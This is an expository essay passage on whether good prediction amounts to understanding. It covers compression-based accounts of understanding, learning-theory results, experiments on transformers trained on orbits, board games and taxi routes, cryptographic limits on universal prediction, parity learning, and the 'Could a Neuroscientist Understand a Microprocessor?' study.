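Queloz and Beckmann hold that someone understands a subject if they have a mental model that preserves the relations between the subject's parts well enough to predict it and to shorten descriptions of it. A new driver may know only to pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red. A mechanic knows that fluid carries heat from the engine to the radiator and that a faulty thermostat can block the flow, so they can work out which repair will help.

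They call compression the "representational shadow" of such a model. Suppose you have to report every hour whether it is raining, which takes 24 symbols a day. If you know that a cold front brings six hours of rain, you can send only the hour the rain starts and any exceptions. The message is shorter because you know about fronts. Someone else could learn to write messages in the same format without knowing why it works.

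Their account also covers why people value simple principles. We often have to decide whom to trust and learn from, but we rarely see enough of a person's past work to judge. So we ask for an explanation, or pose an unusual problem, and take a good answer as a sign that the person will handle new cases well. This favours knowledge that people can demonstrate quickly and teach to others. Limited memory and the need to predict also favour compact models, but Queloz and Beckmann think these pressures alone wouldn't lead us to models as compact as a few elegant laws.

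They express the trade-off as a sum to minimise:

bits for the data given the model + λ × bits for the model

Here λ is the weight we give to simplicity. Suppose a rule of thumb for predicting machine breakdowns takes 200 bits and leaves 10,000 bits unpredicted, while a complicated model takes 5,000 bits and leaves 4,000. If λ is 1, the complicated model has the lower total, 9,000 against 10,200. If λ is 2, the rule of thumb does, with 10,400 against 14,000. The totals are equal when λ is 1.25. A physicist looking for a unifying law may set λ high, and an ethnographer who cares about the details of one culture may set it low.

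If prediction is all that matters, the result is likely to be what Queloz and Beckmann call opaque understanding, in which a model predicts very well but is too complicated to explain or teach. They put many neural networks and large climate models in this category. Newton's mechanics is both simple and accurate, whereas historians use simple models of ambition or economic pressure that help them make sense of a war but would have predicted little of it.

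Queloz and Beckmann's category of opaque understanding makes their position closer to Sutskever's than it first appears. They treat the ability to explain a subject as a sign of understanding, not part of its definition, so a neural network that has captured the relations in its subject understands it even if nobody can follow how. Green, who owns the network, still doesn't understand the subject. Their claim that social life produces our taste for simplicity is less secure than their definition. They argue for it mainly from what a concept of understanding would be useful for, but a solitary thinker with a poor memory and a fear of overfitting would also have reasons to like simple laws.

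### Logic with one connective

Henry Sheffer showed in 1913 that "not both", written ↑, can replace "not", "and", "or", "if" and the other usual logical connectives. "Not A" becomes A ↑ A, and "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B). Jean Nicod showed in 1917 that one axiom, written with this connective, is enough for the whole logic of such connectives.

Few people would find logic easier to understand with such a small vocabulary. Queloz and Beckmann, who take the example from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, answer that the small vocabulary shortens the model but lengthens everything we use it for. Their version of "A if and only if B" has twelve letters, and a shorter version has six, while the usual notation has two. If dropping the other connectives saves 80 bits of definitions but each use of "or" then takes 10 extra bits, the saving is gone after eight uses. Anyone who wanted to shorten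 a long book in this notation would soon introduce an abbreviation for "or", and so bring back the usual connectives.

This answers the worry about length but only part of the worry about use, because two notations can take the same number of bits and still differ in how easily a person can reason with them.

### Knowing roughly what will happen

The philosopher Henk de Regt's criterion deals with use more directly. He calls a theory intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. The standard example is a gas in a sealed container. If we think of the gas as many small moving molecules, we can see without calculating anything that heating it makes them move faster and hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure must rise.

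The criterion fits Hutter's experience with the Mandelbrot set, whose rough layout he could eventually describe without running his program. It also explains what Green lacks. Green can run the trained model on any state of the memory, but can't say in advance, even roughly, what the model will predict when the program restarts with a new hashing rule.

De Regt thinks that to understand a phenomenon, scientists need an explanation of it based on a theory that is intelligible, is consistent and fits the evidence. Queloz and Beckmann object to his claim that understanding a phenomenon is the same as having an explanation of it. They think that understanding is having the right kind of model, and that explaining is trying to pass that model on. The two accounts can agree about most cases, since a person with such a model can usually foresee its main consequences.

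### Skill that nobody can put into words

Some people judge well without being able to explain how. If they understand what they are doing, an account that stresses short, teachable principles seems to leave them out. A chess grandmaster, for example, may see at once that a position is bad without being able to say why. People who sort newly hatched chicks by sex can be very accurate but unable to describe what they look for. Aristotle thought practical wisdom consists in judging particular cases well, and that no set of rules could replace it.

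Queloz and Beckmann reply that a mental model doesn't have to be in words. The grandmaster hasn't memorised every position, and the ability to judge new ones suggests that he or she uses some compact model. Wise people also have expectations about which facts will matter and which response will calm a quarrel. The need to show and teach what one understands encourages explicit principles but doesn't require them, and it encourages them more in physics than in ethics.

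The reply saves the account, but if success with new cases is enough to infer a hidden model, the chick sorter and an image classifier seem to be in the same position. Queloz and Beckmann do say that some abilities rest on something other than a model, such as the strength and reflexes that made Achilles a great fighter. But when nobody can explain a skill, we can't tell from success alone whether it rests on a model of the subject or on a shallow cue. They suggest asking what-if questions and looking at mistakes, because someone with a real model tends to make mistakes that follow from its assumptions. Kepler's laws, for instance, leave out the pull of the planets on one another, so their errors follow a pattern.

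De Regt's criterion concerns theories, so it has little bearing on the chick sorter. But it relies on skill in another way, because there is no complete set of rules for seeing a theory's consequences, and a physicist learns to see them by practice.

### Understanding for whom?

In all these accounts, understanding depends on who has it. Epiplexity changes with the observer's computing power, λ changes with the purpose, and a theory intelligible to a trained physicist may be unintelligible to a beginner. A critic could object that understanding then becomes a matter of taste, and that anyone who feels comfortable with a theory can claim to understand the world.

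But something can depend on a person without being up to that person. Whether you can reach a shelf depends on your height, not on your opinion. Suppose someone finds it natural to think our coin lands heads only 20% of the time. Encoding the 800 heads and 200 tails with that model takes about 1,922 bits, far more than using no model, so the data count against the model however natural it seems.

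The data can't always determine who understands a phenomenon. Two people may have equally accurate models built from different concepts, with each person able to use only their own. There is then no fact about which of them truly understands the phenomenon, unless we say what the understanding is for or think, as many of the philosophers in the previous section do, that only one of the models describes what exists. A phenomenon may also have no accurate model small enough for any human to use. On this view, no human would understand it, even if a machine predicted it perfectly, though a larger mind might.

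## Must a good predictor contain the structure of what it predicts?

People who think that good prediction always brings understanding expect a good enough predictor to capture how the phenomenon works, because they can't see how else it would succeed. Their opponents think it can succeed without doing so. Mathematicians have settled part of the dispute for idealised predictors, and since 2023 researchers have been investigating the question in neural networks trained on board games, taxi routes and planetary orbits.

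### Predicting a sequence and finding a program for it

Solomonoff induction averages over all programs. Someone who wants structure might instead keep only the shortest program and predict with that. Vitányi and Li show that this is a different method, though the two methods' predictions nearly always agree.

The log loss of the full vote never exceeds the length of the shortest program that prints the data. Péter Gács proved that the gap between the two can grow without limit, which refuted Leonid Levin's conjecture that it is always bounded by a constant. But the gap grows very slowly, and for a million-bit string it is at most about 20 bits plus a constant. For almost all sequences it stays bounded, so Vitányi and Li conclude that the shortest descriptions almost always predict well.

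A short description can be false. If a fair coin happens to land tails a thousand times in a row, the shortest two-part description of the results contains the hypothesis that the coin always lands tails. Vitányi and Li accept this, and say that for their method there are only data and no true hypothesis.

Learning theorists study a related question about computers that learn. A learner receives the values of an unknown computable function one at a time, and has to succeed on every function in some class. There are several standards of success:

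- *Next-value prediction.* A program guesses each value before it arrives. It must always give an answer, and it may make only finitely many mistakes on each function in the class.
- *Explanatory identification.* After each value the learner names a program. It must eventually settle for good on one program that computes the function.
- *Behaviourally correct identification.* From some point on, every program the learner names computes the function, but the learner may switch between different programs forever, as someone might between programs A and A' for the string 010101.

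John Case and Carl Smith compared these standards in 1983. If a computer can predict a class of functions, a computer can also identify that class in the explanatory sense. If a computer can identify a class in the explanatory sense, it can also identify it in the behaviourally correct sense, but the converse of each statement is false.

The step from prediction to explanation has a simple proof. The learner keeps a table of the function's values up to the predictor's latest mistake, and outputs the program "print the table, then continue with whatever the predictor guesses". The table changes only when the predictor makes a mistake, so after the last mistake the program stays the same and is correct. For example, suppose the predictor guesses 0 at the start and then always repeats the latest value. If the function's values are 3, 7, 7, 7 and so on, the learner settles on "print 3 and 7,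 then repeat the last value".

This only appears to support the view that prediction brings understanding. The "explanation" is the predictor with a list of corrections attached, so it is unreadable if the predictor is.

The reverse fails for the class of functions whose first value is the number of a program that computes the function. A learner can name that program as soon as it sees the first value. But for any given predictor, we can adapt Putnam's argument to write a program that first prints its own number and then always prints something other than the predictor's guess.

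The ordering depends on the fairly technical requirement that the predictor always give an answer, even on sequences outside the class. For functions in the class, the predictor could run the program whose number it has received. But other sequences may begin with the number of a program that never stops, so this method would not always give an answer. If we let the predictor fail to answer finitely many times, prediction becomes exactly as hard as behaviourally correct identification, since we can predict by running the learner's latest program.

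The theorem doesn't apply to Solomonoff induction because no program computes its predictions. The proof works by copying the predictor's program into the program that the learner outputs, and Solomonoff induction has no such program to copy. Solomonoff induction also learns to predict every computable sequence, whereas no computable learner can identify every computable function by either standard. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone could extract a program from Solomonoff induction's success at prediction.

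### A transformer trained on orbits

Kepler could predict the planets' motion before Newton explained it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network would also get from prediction to explanation. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the kind of network behind most language models.

The training data were 10 million simulated sequences, or 20 billion tokens. Each sequence recorded the positions of a sun and its planets, every week in half the sequences and every six months in the rest. The planets moved according to Newton's laws but didn't pull on one another. The researchers rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 bins covering 100 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the Earth's distance from the Sun, so each bin was about 2 million kilometres wide.

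The network's predictions for solar systems not in its training data had an R² above 0.9999, so they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. The network could also continue orbits accurately for a long time.

Vafa and colleagues then tested how the network learned new tasks. Someone who knows Newton's mechanics needs only a few examples to learn a new quantity that depends on the masses, relative positions and velocities of the bodies. The researchers made 100 small datasets of such quantities and trained the network further on each. If the network had organised its knowledge as Newton did, it should have given similar answers for solar systems in similar states. Instead, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

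They also trained it to predict the force on each planet. After learning from 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it still predicted the rest badly. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The search found a different formula in each of five samples. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and another to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five left out distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when the researchers ran it on a model trained on the true masses, positions and velocities.

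Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network uses different rules of thumb for different parts of the data. That is plausible, but the strange formulas are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because a program that searches for a formula always returns one. The formulas may show only that no simple formula fits.

The force test also depends on the planet's mass, which hardly affects the orbit of a planet much lighter than its sun. Representing that mass would therefore do little to improve the predictions of a network that receives only positions, whereas the model used for comparison received the masses directly.

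The network's accuracy is also further from perfect than it sounds. If positions vary by about 10 AU, an R² of exactly 0.9999 allows a typical error of 0.1 AU, which is nearly as far as the Earth moves in a week (about 0.12 AU).

### Which design choices change the result

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the failure to the bins. The network starts with an unrelated random code for each bin, so it has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. In the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, the best weighted sum for estimating a bin's position from its code had an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network that represents positions this poorly can't calculate distances reliably, let alone a force that depends on their squares. In smaller experiments with sine waves, Liu and colleagues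 found a scaling rule implying that a network with twice as many bins needs about 2.2 times as much data to represent positions equally well.

They then gave the network the coordinates themselves instead of bins. Small errors accumulated until the predicted planet fell into its sun or flew away. Adding random errors to the positions during training prevented this, and the network then forecast better than the best network that used bins, at every amount of data they tried. Vafa and colleagues had found that bins worked better, perhaps because they hadn't added this noise.

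Even so, Newton's force didn't clearly appear until Liu and colleagues limited how many earlier positions the network received. They used weighted sums of its activations to look for the force and for the measurements of the ellipse:

| Positions received | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse | Long forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | more accurate |

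Two positions are enough because of a simple approximation:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Suppose a planet circles the sun at distance 1 with acceleration 1, and the time step is 0.2. One step ago it was at (0.980, −0.199), and now it is at (1, 0). Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull shifts that by 0.04 towards the sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which matches the true position to three decimal places. A network given only two positions has to compute something like this pull. With 100 positions it can fit an ellipse instead, which Liu and colleagues explain is less sensitive to noise.

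The better forecaster was therefore the one that resembled Kepler's theory. This is a problem for the view that improving prediction leads towards the deeper theory, but less of a problem for the view that it leads to some structure, since an ellipse is also structure.

Liu and colleagues speculate that only the network resembling Newton would cope with situations radically unlike its training data. All their planets orbited a fixed sun of the same strength, so the force depended only on the planet's position. Liu and colleagues concede that their method finds a quantity only if the researcher already knows what to look for. Deciding that two positions should be enough also puts part of Newton's theory into the design. Lemos and colleagues built in much more when they recovered the law of gravitation with a neural network in 2023, because their network's design included Newton's laws of motion.

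Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the bins and tried other changes. One was to train the network to report angular momentum as well, a quantity that stays constant along an orbit. Another was to record each planet's position relative to its star. To this they added either a component that calculates with the distances and motions between pairs of bodies, or extra training in predicting how the network's own activations for a body change from one moment to the next. Each network received 32 positions from each of 16 unfamiliar systems and forecast the next 128:

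| Network | Squared position error (AU²) | Drift in angular momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary positions, angular momentum training | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Relative positions | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Relative positions, activation training | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| Relative positions, pairwise component | 0.06 | 0.61 |

In a true orbit, angular momentum would not drift. Both additions to the network with relative positions made its forecasts more accurate but increased its angular momentum drift. With ordinary positions, angular momentum training made the forecasts more accurate and reduced the drift in all three runs. The table gives averages of those runs, which vary a lot, but it suggests that accuracy and correct physics can improve together but don't always.

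Christou and colleagues also repeated the force test, giving each network 25 examples per orbit. They scored the direction of its arrows, which doesn't depend on the planet's mass. An arrow in the direction of the true force scores 1, and one at right angles to it scores 0. The ordinary network averaged 0.34. The best one, with relative positions and activation training, averaged 0.54, the score of an arrow 57 degrees off. When the researchers doubled the star's mass without further training, the scores fell to 0.27 and 0.41. They trained each network only once, so the improvement is uncertain. But the low scores support Vafa and colleagues against the objection about mass.

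### Board games, taxi routes and random programs

An earlier experiment was more encouraging. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and found that they could read the state of the board from its activations. When they changed those activations, its predictions of legal moves changed to match. However, Vafa and colleagues later trained other networks on a million games and then trained them further to report the board. The reported board was often wrong but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

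Two positions in a board game can allow the same moves now and different ones later, so a perfect predictor of whole games must eventually account for the difference. But a transformer receives the full list of earlier moves at each prediction, so it can skip computing part of the board at one move and work it out from the list later, when it affects which moves are legal.

In 2024 Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes in Manhattan. The networks nearly always proposed legal turns, but the maps implied by their routes contained impossible streets, and they performed poorly when detours were required. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) returns to this task with 48-layer networks and six passes through the data instead of one, because performance generally hadn't levelled off after a single pass. Some of the original incoherence may therefore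 have come from ending training too early.

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried to train networks towards Solomonoff induction. A universal machine that runs random bits as programs outputs each string with the probability that the universal prior gives it, so a network that learned to predict these strings perfectly would approximate Solomonoff induction. The researchers had to limit the programs' length and running time. Their proof assumes that the network can represent the right probabilities and that training will find them, assumptions they call unrealistic.

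Larger networks did better, and the largest matched the optimal predictor on one family of sources, in which each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, trained networks on random strings that he had passed through other, randomly generated networks. These trained networks predicted ordinary text and computer code better than chance without training on either. But on some artificial data they did worse than a simple rule based on the last few characters, even though a better rule than that existed. Such networks may eventually become good general predictors, but even matching an optimal predictor's outputs perfectly wouldn't show whether a network contains the program that generated the data or only something that gives the same probabilities.

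### When two predictors' hidden variables can be translated

If two predictors agree about the data but describe them differently, perhaps their descriptions are still translations of each other. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when this must be so. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who each explain two pieces of data, X₁ and X₂, by means of a hidden variable. The theorem assumes two things:

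- *Agreement.* Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- *Mediation.* For each of them, once we know the hidden variable, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.

Alice can then be sure that her variable can be worked out from Bob's, whatever variable he uses, if and only if hers also meets a condition called redundancy. A variable meets this condition if it can be worked out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone.

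Suppose X₁ and X₂ are photographs of the same lamp, each with its own random specks. Alice's hidden variable is whether the lamp is on. Bob's is everything in the first photograph, including the specks. Both variables account for whatever the photographs have in common, and either photograph reveals Alice's variable. We can therefore work out Alice's variable from Bob's, but not Bob's from Alice's, because hers doesn't include the specks.

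The proof uses the same idea. Bob's variable must contain anything that X₁ and X₂ share, which includes Alice's variable, because either one alone is enough to determine it. In the other direction, Bob may choose X₁ or X₂ itself as his hidden variable, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if her variable can be worked out from each of them.

The result also holds approximately. Suppose we toss a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. From the second batch, we can nearly always tell which side came up more often in the first, with an average remaining uncertainty of only 0.058 bits. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias would then leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side it was.

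But sometimes no suitable variable exists. The earlier bits X and Y, for example, agree 90% of the time. Alice can use X as her hidden variable and Bob can use Y. Knowing either one leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the other, so there is no exact translation between them.

The theorem is more encouraging for orbits, because either half of an exact record fixes the ellipse and the planet's timing along it. If we know the strength of the sun's pull, the planet's position and velocity at one moment contain the same information, so we can translate Kepler's description of a particular orbit into Newton's. But the theorem covers only hidden variables that differ from one orbit to another. The law of gravitation was the same for every orbit in these experiments, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a predictor of the orbits contains it.

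The guarantee is also weaker than the word "translation" suggests. Bob's variable may be half of the raw data, in which case the theorem guarantees only that someone could work out the lamp's state from the photograph. It doesn't show that Bob has separated the lamp from the specks, or that the calculation is easy. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that predictors with limited capacity will often use variables like Alice's, because no smaller variable accounts for everything the two pieces of data share. They offer this intuition without a proof.

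### A weak test or weak predictors?

Someone who thinks prediction is too weak a test can point out that the networks predicted well and still failed to learn the law. When Liu and colleagues gave a network more positions, its forecasts improved but it moved further from Newton's law. A defender of prediction can answer that none of these networks came close to optimal prediction. The coarse map, the short training on taxi routes and the errors that an R² of 0.9999 can hide all support that answer.

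Even an optimal predictor of the orbits, though, might not contain Newton's laws. Because the planets didn't pull on one another, every orbit was an ellipse, and Kepler's laws could predict it as well as Newton's. Solomonoff induction would favor Newton's laws only if their program were shorter. A fairer experiment would include planets that disturb one another's paths, since simple ellipses would eventually give wrong predictions.

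The defender can also require success on many more tasks, as the theorems of Richens and colleagues assume. But low error on one kind of record is weak evidence of success across those tasks.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, takes a middle position. He thinks a system understands something if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities and supports reliable predictions. By this standard, neural networks often understand their subjects, but in fragments that each work locally and don't match the variables a scientist would choose. This account fits the changing force formulas and the incomplete Othello boards quite well, but it fits the network that found ellipses less well, since that network seems to have used one description for all its orbits. Training may usually produce fragments, but Liu and colleagues got something more unified by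 changing how they presented the data.

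## Can a limited investigator find the structure that the data fix?

A network trained on orbits may miss Newton's law because Kepler's ellipses predict the same orbits equally well. In other cases, the data allow only one answer, but it is hard to find. Solomonoff induction avoids this difficulty because it has unlimited time and memory, but all other investigators face it, and cryptographers rely on it.

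### A seed that nobody can find

A cryptographic generator is a program that turns a short random string, called the seed, into a long string that looks random. Suppose the generator's design is public, the seed has 128 bits, and we see the first 1,000 bits of output. A wrong seed has about a 2^(−1000) chance of reproducing them. There are about 2^128 wrong seeds, so the expected number that fit is about 2^(−872). The output therefore fixes the seed, which determines all later output. Even 148 bits of output would leave only about a one-in-a-million chance that some wrong seed fits.

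If the generator is good, nobody knows a much better way to find the seed than trying them all. At a trillion seeds a second, that would take about 10^19 years, roughly 800 million times the age of the universe. Yet we could confirm a correct guess in a fraction of a second.

An ideal predictor that knows the design has a total log loss of about 128 bits, plus a few bits to refer to the generator, however long the output runs. A predictor with realistic limits can do no better than guess, so it loses about one bit per bit of output. This assumes that the generator is secure. Nobody has proved that any generator is, although people have tried for decades to break the good ones.

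The example also shows understanding without prediction, the reverse of Green's case. An engineer who knows the design but not the seed can rebuild the generator, explain it, and say what it would print if the seed were different. She still can't predict the next bit, but she lacks only a number, and most people wouldn't say that she fails to understand the generator. To someone who doesn't know the design, the output looks like coin tosses. Epiplexity counts only the structure an observer has time to extract, and by that measure the output would be almost pure noise to this person.

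### Why good codes rule out good universal predictors

A one-way function is easy to calculate but hard to reverse. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in an instant, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. Cryptographers have proved that secure generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. So if one-way functions exist, no fast method can predict every source that a fast program could produce, because any fast method would fail on the output of a secure generator.

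The connection also holds in the other direction. It is easy to calculate the function that takes a random program, runs it for a limited time, and returns whatever it prints. If no function were one-way, we could also reverse this one. Given some data, we could find a program that prints them, chosen more or less at random from all the programs that do, with shorter ones more likely. We could then keep running the program and use its next output as our prediction. This would amount to picking one program at random from a time-limited version of Solomonoff's vote.

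Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin pointed to this connection in 1990. Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) write in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* that Impagliazzo and Levin gave neither an exact statement nor a proof, so other researchers didn't understand the idea well. Hirahara and Nanashima supplied both in 2023, for a predictor that succeeds on average. The predictor works on most data from sources that a short, fast program could have set up. But some data have a much shorter description if we allow unlimited time to decode it, and on those the predictor may be no better than trying every program.

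### A feasible counterpart of Solomonoff's theory

In the 2025 paper, Hirahara and Nanashima ask for a predictor that works on every source of a given size, not just on most of them. The source is an unknown s-bit program that may use randomness and must finish within t steps. In each round, the predictor receives everything the source has printed so far and gives probabilities for the next symbol. It succeeds if its probabilities are within a small error ε of the true ones in all but a small fraction δ of the rounds.

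They prove that such a predictor exists and that its running time is polynomial in t, so doubling t multiplies the time by at most a fixed factor. The number of rounds it needs is proportional to s, much as the total error of Solomonoff induction is limited by the complexity of the source. If the predictor is given the number of rounds in advance, it needs on the order of s/(ε²δ) of them. For a source of 1,000 bits, with ε and δ both at 0.1, that is about a million rounds, ignoring constant factors. Even a method with unlimited time would need about 100,000. This predictor slows down sharply as δ gets smaller. A second version avoids the slowdown but needs many more rounds.

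But the proof assumes that there is a fast program that takes any string and time limit and estimates the length of the string's shortest description. The estimate must be at least the length of the shortest description, however long that takes to decode, and at most slightly more than the length of the shortest one that can be decoded within the time limit.

Such a program would break our generator. Suppose the generator's code takes 5,000 bits and it prints 100,000 bits. The output has a description of about 5,128 bits that decodes quickly, so the estimate would be close to 5,128 or lower. For 100,000 coin tosses, the estimate would almost certainly be close to 100,000. Anyone with the program could tell the two apart, which a secure generator is supposed to prevent. So the assumption is false if one-way functions exist, as most cryptographers believe.

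The theorem is still informative, because it wasn't clear before that being able to measure short descriptions quickly would be enough for quick prediction. But the theorem gives no reason to expect a universal predictor if secure codes are possible.

Hirahara and Nanashima also prove, without any unproven assumption, that a fast method can predict a source of bits to any fixed accuracy exactly when fast programs can compress the source's records one short block at a time. The programs may read all the earlier blocks, and the compressed record must be at most slightly longer than the unavoidable randomness in the source.

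The method behind this result draws random programs and runs each one on the earlier blocks until one prints the beginning of the current block. It then predicts whatever that program prints next. If the current block has 10 bits so far, this takes about 1,000 tries, times a constant that may be enormous. With enough time per prediction, the method does well on any source on which some other fast method does well. For each version of the method, Putnam's argument still produces a sequence that it fails to predict, but a version with more time can predict that sequence.

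The method offers very little help in understanding the source. Each prediction comes from whichever random program happened to fit, and the next may come from a quite different program. So even where prediction is feasible, it does not necessarily give anyone a readable description of the source.

### Finding a hidden parity

The difficulty of finding a rule can also depend on what the record contains. Suppose each example consists of 1,000 random bits and a label, and someone has secretly chosen a subset of the 1,000 positions. The label is 1 if the sum of the bits in those positions is odd and 0 if it is even. Computer scientists call such a rule a parity.

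Random examples soon fix the subset. A wrong subset differs from the right one in some positions, and it gives the wrong label whenever the bits in those positions have an odd sum. This happens half the time, so each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong subsets. With 2^1000 possible subsets, the chance that any wrong one survives 1,020 examples is about one in a million.

Finding the subset is also easy for an investigator who treats each example as an equation about which positions are in the subset. A computer can solve 1,000 such equations in roughly a billion simple steps, using the elimination method taught in school, adapted to odd and even numbers.

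Now suppose each label has a 10% chance of being wrong. The data still fix the subset if we collect, say, 10,000 examples. The right subset agrees with about 9,000 of the labels and a wrong one with about 5,000. The chance that any wrong subset agrees with 8,500 or more is less than 2^(−2900).

But elimination no longer works, because it adds equations together and the errors build up. The sum of two equations is wrong 18% of the time. The sum of 500 is right with a probability within 10^(−48) of one half, so it is useless. We could instead pick 1,000 examples at random and hope that all their labels are correct, but the chance of that is about 1 in 10^46. Better methods are known, but the time they need still grows almost exponentially with the number of bits. Nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible, but researchers believe it because they have found none in decades of searching.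 Some cryptographic schemes rely on this assumption.

Neural networks have trouble learning large parities even when every label is correct. Gradient descent, the usual way to train them, makes many small adjustments, each in the direction that most improves the predictions. If the right subset has 500 positions, a guess with 499 of them predicts no better than a coin toss, so there is almost no improvement to follow. Red warned about this situation in the hash-table dialogue, where the parts of an idea are useless until they are all in place. But Boaz Barak and colleagues reported in 2022 that ordinary training does find subsets of only a few positions, usually after a long period in which the predictions hardly improve.

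The search becomes manageable if each example also shows the intermediate steps, as running totals recorded as odd or even. The first total covers one chosen position, the second covers two, and so on up to the full subset. Each total adds one bit to the one before, so there are at most 1,000 possibilities to check at each step, or about half a million altogether for a subset of 500 positions. This works even if 10% of the totals are wrong, because the right bit still matches the change between consecutive totals 82% of the time, while a wrong bit matches it only half the time.

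Neural networks provably benefit in the same way. Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua showed in 2022 that a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, can learn to compute a parity in a reasonable number of gradient descent steps if the training data include intermediate results. Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki showed in 2024 that a simple one-layer transformer can learn to compute a parity in a single gradient step if it receives the correct intermediate results during training.

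This is good evidence for Red's general claim that data can determine an answer and still be the wrong data to learn it from. It also supports the claim about concepts, since anyone who thinks of the examples as equations can solve the noiseless version in seconds, while gradient descent makes no progress with the same examples.

But the analogy with Green is imperfect. Whoever writes down the running totals must already know the subset, and the totals almost reveal it. The learner also knows, or is built on the assumption, that the label comes from combining bits step by step. Green doesn't know what kind of rule to look for and has nobody to write out the steps.

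The example even counts against Red in one respect. A computer that calculates a parity keeps the running totals in its memory, just as a computer that runs a generator has to store the seed or an equivalent. In both cases, an observer who sees only the output faces a hopeless search, while one who can read the memory may find the answer quickly. Red is right that memory is hard to interpret, but it can contain intermediate steps that are missing from the output.

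### Neuroscientists and a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how much standard neuroscience methods could reveal about a computer chip from data on its inner workings. They used the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that powered the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Engineers understand this chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could compare their results with the right answer.

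An earlier team had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how all 3,510 of its main transistors are connected, and built a simulator accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours" and recorded ten seconds of each. They could see the state of every transistor at every moment and change any of them, which is far more access than neuroscientists have to a brain.

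They also said in advance what a good answer would look like. It would match what electrical engineering students learn about the chip. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in registers (small stores on the chip). The part that does the arithmetic contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

In one experiment, they disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still started. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any one of another 1,565 made no difference. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. (These figures add up to 3,511, so one must be slightly off.) Some of the 186 stopped only Donkey Kong, but they do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, and aren't specialised for that game.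 It was just the only one of the three that happened to depend on those jobs while starting up.

The other methods also gave results that looked like discoveries:

| Method | What it found | What was wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types", including some that store a bit and some that reverse one | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
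| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with a strong preference for certain brightnesses | None of the five examples shown is directly involved in setting the brightness |
| Averaging the activity of each region | Rhythms much like those in brains | They are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past helps to predict another's future (Granger causality) | Some true influences, such as the registers on the accumulator, which holds results | It missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in Pitfall |
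| Reducing all activity to six patterns | Patterns that match the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | They don't explain how the chip processes information |

None of these methods revealed the adders or the cycle of reading, decoding and carrying out instructions. Yet the researchers were running their experiments on a simulator that predicted the chip's behavior perfectly, including what would happen if they changed any transistor. They had a small version of Deutsch's oracle, and nearly all the work of understanding the chip remained. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proposes a definition on which storing a full simulation of a system doesn't count as reverse-engineering it.

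The experiment shows less about what determined investigators could achieve. Jonas and Kording describe it as a test of the naive use of these methods. They ran each analysis without following up its leads, and a team that had found the clock and the read-write signal would probably have gone on to ask what the chip reads and when. They also judged the results themselves, already knowing how the chip works, and did not test what people who had never heard of adders could learn by studying it for years.

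### Wrong methods or an untypical system?

The paper divided neuroscientists before it was published. In 2016, Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reported that when Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some people told him they'd had the same idea years earlier, while others accused him of attacking a straw man. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador agreed that it isn't clear whether current methods could ever show how the brain computes.

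Some critics blame the methods. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, argue that disabling one part at a time is misleading because parts work together. Suppose a machine has two pumps and needs only one. Removing either pump alone makes no difference, so this method suggests that neither matters, but removing both stops the machine. A measure called the Shapley value gives each part fair credit by removing parts in many different orders and averaging the damage each removal does. Each pump gets half the credit because it is removed second in half of the orders.

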